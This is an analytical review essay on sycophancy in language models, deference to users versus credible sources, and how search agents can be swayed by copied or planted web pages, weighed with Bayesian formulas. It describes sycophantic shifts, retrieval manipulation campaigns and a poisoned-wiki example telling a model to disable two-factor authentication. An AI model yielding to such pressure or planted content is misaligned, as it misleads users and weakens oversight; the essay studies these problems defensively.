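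Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose a different account in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* Models revise their answers in response to many kinds of information in the context, which is usually helpful because that information may be newer or better than what they learned in training. A user's opinion is also part of the context, and on this account, sycophancy occurs when a model gives that opinion more weight than the evidence for it justifies.

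If models defer mainly as a way to gain approval, a claim should have the most influence when it comes from the user, and less when the user can't see the answer. If they mainly treat the context as evidence, a claim should have more influence when its source looks more reliable, regardless of who sees the answer. Both accounts could be partly true, because training on ratings might have taught models to give users' opinions too much weight as evidence.

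### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible. They varied only the source of the claim, which was the user ("I believe the answer is…"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

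The models adopted a wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the professor's more often.

The lookup tool was among the most influential sources, but most models shifted their answers nearly as much when the user merely reported what the tool had said. A user or a web page might therefore gain influence by claiming that a better source supports it.

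The user still had some special influence, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, separates this influence from the effect of hearing anyone's opinion. It compares the probability a model gives to an outcome when nobody has predicted it, when an unspecified person has, and when the user has. It measures the changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that the effect of hearing any person's prediction and the added effect of hearing it from the user sum to the total change.

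Suppose the probability an agent gives an outcome rises from 50% to 60% when someone predicts that outcome, and to 70% when that person is the user. The two increases are 0.41 and 0.44 in log-odds, so only about half of the total shift depends on the prediction being the user's. Comparing only the 50% and the 70% would attribute the whole shift to sycophancy.

### Hiding the answer from the user

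Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information when it mattered.

This is evidence against the idea that models privately reject the user's answer but give it anyway to please the user. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour comes from. In both conditions, the model was told that only correctness affected the score, so it had little reason to seek approval in either. If training has rewarded agreement often enough, a model may also keep agreeing when the user isn't there to approve.

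### Less sycophancy, less updating

The researchers then added questions that the models had initially answered wrongly, each paired with a suggestion of the correct answer. These made up half of the new set. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

Opus looks much better than Sonnet when judged only by how often it followed the user. But if Opus adopted 27% of a credible source's suggestions overall, it adopted at most about 54% of the correct ones. By the same reasoning, Sonnet adopted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Sonnet also distinguished more between the user and the credible source, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus.

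Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. One told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user was right, and another told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. Neither mentioned other sources, but the models also became less likely to follow credible ones. The reduction in sycophancy was closely correlated with the reduction in following credible sources, at 0.87 for the four GPT and Claude models and 0.90 for two small open-weight models.

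With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, the milder prompt cut the rate of deference to the user from 57.4% to 21.8%. But it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test with no user opinions in it, from 57.0% to 35.9%. When the user gave even a token reason, such as that the question's wording ruled out the other options, Llama still deferred 79.2% of the time.

### Removing 1,000 weights

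To find out whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that support sycophancy. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers collected 512 examples each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B giving way to a user, and gave every weight w the score

score(w) = average of −w · ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ measures how unlikely the model finds the sycophantic answer. A high score predicts that setting the weight to zero would make such answers less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, about one in ten million.

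On new questions, Llama deferred to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed these rates by at most half a percentage point. Performance on most other tasks stayed close to the original.

None of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source, but the altered models also responded less to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model towards the answer the claim supported.

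| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama moved 35% less towards users' wrong answers, but it also moved 53% less towards reliable sources' correct ones. Qwen did better, moving 42% less towards users' wrong answers and 25% less towards the sources' correct ones.

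The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before (30.2% for Qwen and 38.8% for Llama). When they reran the original selection with new examples, the overlap was 69.9% for Qwen and 84.7% for Llama. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy set by about 1%.

The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but the overlap is less than half of what the reruns produced. Some of the remaining weights may respond specifically to users. The shared weights might help the model judge evidence, or they might do something simpler, such as picking up an answer option that the prompt mentions. The comparison with factual recall can't rule out the simpler explanation, because the recall prompts contained no claims. The method also requires access to a model's weights,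 so the researchers couldn't apply it to the GPT and Claude models.

This is the closest comparison so far between deference to users and deference to sources, but it uses factual multiple-choice questions, not questions about values. The sources were single sentences or bare tool results rather than web pages with arguments. A stated accuracy of 90% also has no obvious equivalent for a moral claim, because there is no answer key for scoring an ethicist's past answers on abortion.

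Deference on moral questions may also work differently. After the pruning, Llama still reversed 28% of its moral judgments under pressure from a user, down from 33%, and Qwen reversed 52%, down from 54%. Pruning did not consistently reduce excessive praise or validation either.

### Political wording and identity

Users can signal their politics without stating an opinion. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote matched pairs of political questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". If a model's stance shifts towards the politics that a prompt signals, they call this "ideological mimicry".

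Changing the terms made seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs on average, compared with 4.2% for three closed models. The open-weight models switched in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but 9.8% of free-text pairs, and the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the answers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9%.

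The paired terms differ slightly in meaning, because "illegal" adds a judgment that "undocumented" doesn't. But neither gives the model a reason to prefer one immigration policy over another.

The models' answers also changed depending on whether a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative. The average difference was 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale for the open-weight models, 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. This comparison excludes Gemini because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with biographies.

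A user's politics are not evidence about the best immigration policy, so these shifts fit the approval account better than the results on factual questions do. A model might also be tailoring its answer to the user, which people sometimes want. But in *MILLSTONE*, arguments changed models' stances even though the user had expressed no view, so approval can't be the whole explanation for shifts on contested issues.

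Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, gave models a few example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, then asked them a new political question. The examples shifted the answers of larger and newer models, especially on economic freedom. Instructions in the system prompt to take a left-wing or right-wing position had little effect on most models. The models may have inferred the user's politics from the examples, or they may just have continued the pattern.

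Models can often work out a user's politics from conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users revealed their views over seven turns. On the three topics with five levels of ideology, every system tested placed the users in the right order from left to right.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students. The participants judged that GPT-4.1 Mini had inferred their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. The models' explanations of political topics reflected the participants' views more closely only when the inference was accurate, and the increase was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

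Another kind of sycophancy is approving too readily of the user's conduct when giving personal advice. Even unrelated synthetic conversations, which contained no information about the user, raised it by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Memory profiles of the real users raised it by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

### The Pander Score

Tests that count reversed answers miss smaller concessions. A model might call a claim "doubtful" to a sceptic and "plausible" to a believer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure this kind of shift using 349 claims about the world, such as that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety by more than a certain amount. For each claim, language models wrote 32 prompts from users with varying degrees of belief. Other models then estimated the probability that each prompt implied for the claim (v)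 and the probability that each reply implied (c). For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

log-odds(c) = α + β · log-odds(v).

The Pander Score is the average slope β multiplied by 100. If a user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%, an otherwise neutral model with a score of 28 would move from about 40% to 60%. With a score of 70, it would move from about 27% to 73%.

In August 2026, leading models' scores in conversation ranged from 1 (indistinguishable from zero) for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16. The researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence, so the scores shouldn't include justified updates based on facts the user supplied.

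Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task than when the user discussed the claim. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, Gemini 3.7 Flash to 65 and GLM-5.2 to 70. These figures cover only tasks for which the user would clearly need accurate information. In one task, the user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 used that number, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

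Research agents usually receive tasks, so the higher scores may be more relevant to them, although the test did not involve web search. For tasks, one of the two judging models gave scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other, though both ranked the models in nearly the same order.

Botas and colleagues caution that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would also score well. A score near zero means that a user's attitude doesn't move the model, but the score doesn't measure whether good evidence would.

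### Receptiveness without deference

A polite reply can look like a concession. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied Reddit posts that ask whether the poster behaved badly. They had a model rewrite critical replies to acknowledge the poster's perspective, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Common measures of sycophancy still rated the rewritten replies as more sycophantic. The judge in a study of stance shift could similarly mistake a fair summary of a web page's argument for agreement with it.

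Isley and colleagues measured deference by asking models about each conflict twice, once as told by the author and once in a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the author's perspective made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model was more lenient towards the author. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

The result for Sonnet is striking because the same model adopted 78% of users' suggestions in the factual experiment. The tests differ in form as well as subject, since a Reddit author tells one side of a story but doesn't say "I believe the answer is…". Still, a model's deference on factual questions may be a poor predictor of its deference on moral ones.

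Telling Sonnet and Gemini to be more receptive also made them more deferential, raising Sonnet's deference score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answer first and then revised only how they expressed it, they became more receptive but their deference scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. A research agent could perhaps do something similar by settling its conclusion before adapting the report to its reader, but nobody seems to have tested this with retrieved pages.

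### How a slanted question can slant the search

A user's opinion can also affect which pages the model reads. In the earlier formula for an agent that searches, the question x appears in both p(c | x) and p(y | x, c), so a slanted question can change both which pages the agent retrieves and how it answers after reading them.

In an invented example, a neutral question about rent control retrieves mostly favourable pages in half of the runs and mostly critical pages in the other half. The model supports rent control 80% of the time after favourable pages and 40% after critical ones, or 60% overall. A supporter's wording raises the share of runs with favourable pages to 70%, and also makes the model 10 percentage points more likely to support rent control whichever pages it reads. The change in search results alone would raise support to 68%, the increased agreement with the user alone would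 raise it to 70%, and both together would raise it to 78%.

If models trust credible sources more than users, a web search may make the user's opinion more persuasive to the model. The model might discount "I think rent control works", but then search for evidence that it works, find several institutions that agree, and repeat the user's opinion with citations.

Search software can also tilt an agent's answers toward the user's view, even if the model itself is not sycophantic. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) compared searches for a statement supporting a view, such as that ChatGPT will do more harm than good, with searches for a statement opposing it. The retrieval programs tended to favour documents that shared the query's perspective. However, agents usually rewrite the user's question before searching, which could remove or preserve the slant.

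A slanted search does not always change the answer much. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) used a fact-checking system in which Llama 3.1 8B first writes an imaginary article about a claim and then searches for similar text. They told the model to write articles supporting, refuting or neutrally assessing each of 500 claims. The supporting and refuting articles led to quite different evidence, with an average overlap of 0.42, where 1 means identical sets, but the final verdicts changed little. The claims were factual, and the search covered a prepared collection, so the result may not apply to a question about something like rent control. The model also sometimes refused to write articles supporting claims it considered false, which tilted the search against those claims.

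*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests the whole process most directly, by giving agents a possible answer before they search. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely, and a correct one generally raised it. Suggestions that the agents had generated themselves had smaller and less consistent effects. But the agents' suggestions also differed from the users' in content and in how often they were right, so the comparison doesn't isolate the user's influence.

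Judging by the agents' queries, the user's suggestion seems to have affected the search as well as the final answer. The reason is unclear because the search engine ranked pages by the words in the suggestion. An agent that preferred the user's answer would have found similar pages to one that merely repeated the user's words. Amirshahi and colleagues avoided this problem in their health study by varying the user's wording while keeping the documents fixed, but that design leaves out the search.

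Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer had mixed results. An agent built on a Qwen model opened pages with counter-evidence 22.5 points more often and became 23.0 points more accurate. A GLM agent became 30.1 points more accurate, although how often it opened such pages changed by only 1.5 points. A MiniMax agent opened them 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

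## When a model ought to change its answer

A change in stance can make a model better or worse. A test that measures only movement does not distinguish a model that gives up a false belief after reading a good page from one that gives up a true belief after reading five copies of a bad page. Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say whether models should be open-minded, because one user may welcome a shift that another objects to. They also write that their open-mindedness score "measures susceptibility to opinion manipulation", so a high score could be a strength or a weakness.

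Whether a model should change its answer depends on what the pages justify. A model is stable to evidence if its answer depends on how well the pages support each side. Stronger evidence moves it further, and equally strong evidence leads it to the same answer however the pages are worded or ordered. A model is stable to manipulation if nobody can move its answer by changing things irrelevant to the question, such as the number of copies of a page. A model that never changed its answer would be perfectly stable to manipulation, but good evidence wouldn't move it either. Prompts against sycophancy had some of this effect, since they also made models follow reliable sources less.

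### What the model could have known

An update is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it. Shapira and colleagues argue against judging an update by whether the new answer turns out to be correct, because the model can't know that when it answers. Suppose three newspapers, each with its own reporter in parliament, write that a bill has passed, and a model changes its answer from "pending" to "passed". If officials find a counting error the next day and the bill fails, the model was still justified in changing its answer. If the bill really had passed but the model had changed its answer only because a user insisted, the new answer would have been correct by luck.

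This standard leaves open what counts as available. An agent might draw the correct conclusion from the one page it has read and still be at fault for not reading a second. In the *DRNoise* experiments, GPT-5.4 often stopped searching before it found the records that refuted a false page. Its answer may have been reasonable given what it had read, but not given what it could have found with a few more searches. It seems right to judge a research agent by what it could have found within the time and money the user allowed.

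### Bayes' rule and copied pages

For factual claims, Bayes' rule gives the size of the warranted update. It is simplest to state in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × weight of the evidence.

The weight of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

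Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25, to the claim that a food additive causes headaches. It checks five health websites. Each site has a 0.6 chance of carrying a page that supports the claim if the claim is true, and 0.2 if it is false, so finding one such page should multiply the model's odds by 3. All five sites carry one.

If the sites reached their conclusions independently, the weights multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which raises the odds to about 61 and the probability to 0.98. If all five pages are copies of one article, the four extra copies add no evidence, so the weight stays at 3 and the probability rises only to 0.43. The model should be fairly sure of the claim in the first case and still doubtful in the second, even though the text in its context might be the same.

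Usually the model can't tell which case it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that all five sites took their page from a single source. The weight is then

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 6.4,

and the probability rises to 0.62. A small suspicion of copying removes most of the force of five agreeing pages, because independent sites would rarely all agree by accident if the claim were false, whereas copies agree every time. The models in the repetition experiments made roughly the opposite mistake, since paraphrases of one page moved them about as much as separate pages did.

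### Planted pages

A page might also exist because someone wanted it to, whatever the truth. Let h be the chance that an honest site carries a supporting page if the claim is true, and f the chance if it is false. Let a be the probability that someone would post the page regardless. The page's weight is then

((1 − a)h + a) / ((1 − a)f + a).

With h = 0.6, f = 0.2 and no planting, the weight is 3. It falls to 2.29 when a is 0.1, and to 1.33 (0.8 / 0.6) when a is 0.5. At a weight of 1.33, one page raises the probability of the claim only from 0.2 to 0.25.

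The weight of five agreeing pages depends heavily on whether they were planted separately or together. The table gives this weight under different assumptions, each starting from a probability of 0.2.

| How the five pages came about | Combined weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sites | 243 | 0.98 |
| Two independent sources, each copied | 9 | 0.69 |
| 10% chance that all five share one source | 6.4 | 0.62 |
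| Each page has its own 50% chance of being planted | 4.2 | 0.51 |
| One source, copied five times | 3 | 0.43 |
| 50% chance that one campaign posts all five | 1.08 | 0.21 |

In the last row, five pages are weaker evidence than one page with the same 50% chance of being planted. Even if the claim is true, five honest sites would all support it only 8% of the time, whereas the campaign always produces five supporting pages. Complete agreement is therefore stronger evidence of the campaign than of the truth. On topics known to attract campaigns, a model should give unanimous search results less weight than a large majority with some dissent.

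The formula assumes that planting is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If people plant pages mainly to support false claims, a page that supports a claim can be evidence against it. With a 20% chance of planting when the claim is true and 80% when it is false, the weight is 0.68 / 0.84, or 0.81, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 0.2 to 0.17.

Nobody knows h, f or a for a real website, so an agent can't calculate the answer exactly. The formula also treats a page as testimony, whose reliability depends on the process that produced it. But a mathematical proof is valid whoever posts it, and a model that can check the steps doesn't need to consider the author's motives. Published data fall between testimony and proof, because a campaign can report real studies accurately and leave out others. An agent therefore has good reason to prefer pages whose contents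 it can check, and to look for omissions even when every statement on a page is correct.

### Separating facts from values

Bayes' rule alone can't settle a contested question, because the answer also depends on what matters and how much. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version of the company's rules for its models, recommends that an AI explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments, especially where values conflict.

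Take the question of whether a city should lower its speed limit to 20 miles per hour. Suppose the lower limit would prevent S serious injuries a year and cost drivers H hours of extra travel. If preventing one serious injury is worth v hours of delay, the city should lower the limit when

S × v > H.

S and H are matters of fact, and v is a value judgment. Say a model starts with S = 20, H = 400,000 and v = 10,000. The benefit is worth 200,000 hours, less than the cost, so the model opposes the change. It then retrieves a careful study that puts S at 50. The benefit rises to 500,000 hours, and the model now supports the change, with its values unaltered.

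Now suppose the model had instead found an essay arguing that 10,000 hours is far too low a figure for a life-changing injury and that 25,000 is closer to right. With S still at 20, the benefit is again 500,000 hours and the model again switches sides. The study would give almost anyone a reason to revise S, but agreeing with the essay means accepting a different value judgment.

The model could avoid choosing v by reporting the break-even point, H / S. Before the study, the lower limit was worthwhile only for people who would accept more than 20,000 hours of delay to prevent one injury. After the study, the figure was 8,000. The evidence changes the model's answer, and readers can still apply their own values to it.

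Facts and values are harder to separate in real questions. The inequality leaves out noise and children who could walk to school on slower streets, and deciding whether to include them is itself a value judgment. Facts can also inform values. An essay describing daily life after a brain injury supplies information that the model or its user may not have considered when settling on 10,000 hours.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

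Suppose a respected ethicist states on a web page, without argument, that 10,000 hours is too low. Most people would take an expert's word for the number of road injuries in a city, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone should do the same for a moral claim.

Alison Hills, a leading critic of relying on moral testimony, argues that it may pass on the knowledge that an act is wrong but not an understanding of why, which people need to act well for the right reasons. Defenders reply that some people do judge moral questions better than others, through experience or careful thought, and that ignoring them would be arrogant. Their most convincing cases involve people who know something from their own experience. A wheelchair user who describes a certain kind of help as humiliating gives others a reason to stop offering it, even if they can't see the humiliation for themselves.

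Moral experts are also hard to identify. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but Sarah McGrath has pointed out that moral judgments have no comparable independent check. In the terms used above, h and f are unknown for moral claims, and it isn't clear that h is larger than f. For centuries, published opinion in Europe overwhelmingly favoured the subordination of women. A reader who counted the pages on each side would have become more confident of a view that most people now reject.

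A language model's users need moral understanding, even if the model itself probably does not, and they receive its verdicts as testimony. If Hills is right, giving users only verdicts does them a disservice even when the verdicts are good, so the model should also give the reasons.

Readers can assess an argument without trusting its author, unlike testimony. Suppose the essay on speed limits points out that the city already accepts 25,000 hours of delay on its railways to prevent one serious injury. A model that uses a figure of 10,000 hours for roads then needs to explain or remove the inconsistency, whether or not a campaigner wrote the essay. But a second essay with the same argument adds nothing, even if its author thought of it independently. The number of pages supporting a view is therefore an even worse guide on questions of value than on questions of fact.

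### Hearing opponents without yielding to them

The classic defence of listening to the other side is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which inspired *MILLSTONE*. Mill argues that an unpopular opinion may be true or contain part of the truth that the accepted one lacks. He also argues that even when the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as a prejudice, with little understanding of the reasons for it.

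Mill argued for hearing opponents, and someone can do that and reasonably keep the same view. A model that read the best case against its position, answered it and didn't change its view would satisfy Mill, but *MILLSTONE* would give it an open-mindedness score of zero. Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who sincerely believe them, and a hundred websites with one owner don't provide that.

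Dan Sperber and colleagues coined the term "epistemic vigilance" for the abilities people use to avoid being misled by others. People judge the source by whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and the content by whether the claim fits what they already know. Each check catches false claims that the other misses. A false claim from an unknown author may fit everything the reader believes, and a reputable website may carry a false claim because someone has hacked it.

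OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, includes an example of the second kind. A user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the wiki, mixing genuine updates with instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The source looks sound and the user has vouched for it, so only the content can reveal the attack. The model should ask for confirmation before changing anything.

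However, content checks can also keep a model from learning. If it rejects whatever conflicts with its existing beliefs, it will reject accurate pages that surprise it, which are the ones it could learn the most from.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, including in cases that matter for retrieval. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Cass Sunstein's broader definition covers influence that doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, whether or not it is hidden. Robert Noggle focuses on the manipulator's aim, which is to make other people believe, want or feel something that falls short of the manipulator's own standards for good belief, desire or emotion.

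Under Noggle's account, the page that reports only the five unfavourable studies of rent control is manipulative if its author thinks the omitted studies are good and hopes nobody finds them, but not if the author sincerely thinks they are worthless. The text could be identical in both cases. Sunstein's test gives no clear answer either, since a detailed review of five studies engages a reader's reflection quite thoroughly.

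Posting ten paraphrases under ten names is an easier case. It hides the shared authorship and exploits a known weakness in models, so it is manipulation by the first definition. It is also manipulation by Noggle's definition if the page owner would not personally count ten paraphrases as ten pieces of evidence.

These definitions are useful for judging authors but less useful for setting a standard for models, because a model that reads a page usually can't see what the author intended. A more practical standard is that a page has too much influence if it moves the model further than the page's evidence warrants, whatever the author's motives. If the model can't tell an honest campaigner's selective page from a cynical lobbyist's, the two should have the same effect. Suspected motives still matter as evidence, because they raise the model's estimate of a, which reduces the page's weight.

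### Authority and evidence in developers' rules

Developers' rules cover commands on web pages more fully than they cover arguments. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks sources of instructions in six levels, with the company's unbreakable rules first and search results last, among the material with "No Authority". The model should ignore instructions in that material unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

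Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives similar guidance. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information to consider, not commands to obey. Claude should also be sceptical of unreliable websites.

A page can have no authority and still be excellent evidence, so a rule about authority doesn't settle how much an essay on rent control should change a model's view. Mowshowitz makes the related criticism that many of the examples added to the new Spec teach a model little about difficult cases, because several considerations support the same answer.

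### Following the balance of argument

A model could adopt whichever side has the better arguments among the pages it has read. On factual questions, a careful version of this policy is Bayes' rule. On questions of value, the policy is attractive mainly because it allows the model's baseline answer to be corrected. That answer also comes from text, which the model's developer selected and its trainers reinforced, and there is no reason to assume that this text was better balanced than the results of a good search.

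One objection to the policy is that it gives power over the model's values to whoever supplies the pages. Triedman and Shmatikov warn that someone who controlled an authoritative source, or the ranking of search results, would have tremendous power over the opinions that models express. Weighing arguments by their quality rather than their number would help against crude repetition. But to decide whether an argument about injuries is better than one about lost time, the model needs some view of how much injuries and lost time matter, so it can't get all of its values from the arguments.

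The policy also affects users who never asked for the model's opinion. The October 2026 Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model that privately decides what people really want, or what society should choose, "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". A model that was persuaded by an essay and later recommended policies on that basis would be doing something close to this.

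### Reporting the range of views

The model could instead describe the main positions and adopt none of them. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, give this policy a mathematical basis. When a question has a correct answer, more documents should reduce uncertainty until one answer remains. But uncertainty about a question of opinion reflects real differences between people, so more documents should bring the model closer to the true spread of views without reducing it to a single view. Of the 36 retrieval benchmarks they surveyed, only one tested whether systems could combine opinions.

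They measure success by how much the spread of retrieved opinions would have to change to match the spread in the whole collection. If 70% of sellers on a forum dislike a fee and 90% of the retrieved posts do, a fifth of the posts would have to change sides. To narrow such gaps, they built a system that labels each document with the opinions in it and some details about who holds them. It reduced the gap by 18% to 48% on seller forums and hotel reviews, but on the forums, the share of seller revenue bands represented in the results fell from 78.3% to 68.1%.

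OpenAI's stated aims are close to this policy, though less mathematical. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI promises objectivity "by default, with the user in control". The October 2026 Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise give balanced information on political questions and, by default, not volunteer opinions on them.

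The main weakness of this policy is that users aren't always asking about the spread of opinion. "What do small business owners think about the current tax policy?", an example from Agrawal and colleagues, is a factual question about opinions. Someone who asks whether the tax policy is fair wants to know something else, and a breakdown of the replies would be a poor answer to whether slavery was wrong. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* describes vague both-sides treatment as a common way for institutions to avoid looking biased, and says it isn't good enough when the stakes are high.

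A range can also be manipulated. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the true spread of opinion from the collection of documents, so a campaign that adds a thousand posts changes the spread that an ideal answer should match. Their formula for that answer also rewards diversity, and with enough weight on that reward, a model would score best by making a 90–10 split look closer to even than it is.

Sometimes an agent can't stay neutral, such as when it has to choose between a vegan restaurant and a steakhouse. It could ask the user, but an agent that asked about every such choice would be of little use.

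### Keeping values stable while revising facts

Under a third policy, the model revises its factual beliefs freely but takes its values from its developer and user, not from web pages. In the speed-limit example, the model could revise S after reading the study, but it would not revise v because of the essay. It would still report the essay's argument if a user wanted to know what people say about the issue.

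Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, lower-ranked text must not influence how the model interprets its highest principles, even if the text contains a moral argument, such as a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. The constitution encourages Claude to approach moral questions with the same humility it would bring to open factual ones. But it makes an exception for a short list of absolute prohibitions, which Claude should refuse to violate even if it finds an argument for doing so interesting and plausible.

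The planting formula suggests why it can be rational for a model to grant that an argument is plausible and still refuse to act on it. If most people who send a model clever arguments for helping with a weapon want the weapon, then receiving such an argument is evidence that something is wrong. This reasoning is much weaker for speed limits or rent control, where plenty of honest people argue on both sides and a mistake by the model does less harm.

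The strongest objection is that stable values may preserve a developer's errors. If a company had trained a model on respectable opinion in 1950, the model would have condemned homosexuality, and this policy would have kept it from changing its answer even when it retrieved good arguments against that view. Today's models may have blind spots too. In *MILLSTONE*, they all answered that AI is good for society. That may be correct, but AI companies trained them, so outsiders would want to be able to challenge the answer.

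A developer's error also spreads further than an individual's, because the same model talks to millions of people. The developer can change the model's values just as widely. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI decided for all of its users to cut back passages that had asked its models to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described the cuts as part of retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

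OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company's models follow instructions from developers and users even when some people disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Leaving many choices to users limits the company's influence, but its fixed rules and defaults still settle some moral questions, and most users never change a default.

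Defenders of stable values can answer that a published document is a better place to correct a mistake than a model's context. Critics can read the document, argue about it in public and compare one version with the next, as Mowshowitz did. Nobody can do that with a view that a model picked up from a web page during one conversation. The strength of this argument depends on how good the process for revising the document is, and the developer controls that process.

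Under the October 2026 Spec, according to Mowshowitz, a model should voice any disagreement with decisions made about it while continuing to accept human oversight and correction. If it encountered a convincing argument against one of its values, it could then report the argument to people who can change the underlying rule, without acting on it first. Such reports would do little good unless the developer read them and sometimes changed its mind.

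## How to test for both kinds of stability

A single score for stability is misleading. A model that rarely changes its views, even when given good evidence, can do well on a test of resistance to manipulation, and a model that accepts most claims it reads, true or false, can do well on a test of response to evidence.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both for 23 open-weight models. Each model answered questions alone, then again after a prompt told it that several other models agreed on a different answer. Resistance was the share of correct answers a model kept when the others were wrong, and receptivity was the share of its errors it corrected when they were right. Reflection, an existing method for reducing conformity, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity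 by 15.3. Four other prompts also raised one while lowering the other.

Asking the models to work through each problem before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but only in subjects where they could reliably derive the answer themselves. On harder science questions and factual recall, this method had the same trade-off as the others. A model can't derive the right answer to a contested question in this way, so a gain in resistance there may well come with a loss of receptivity.

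### A paired test

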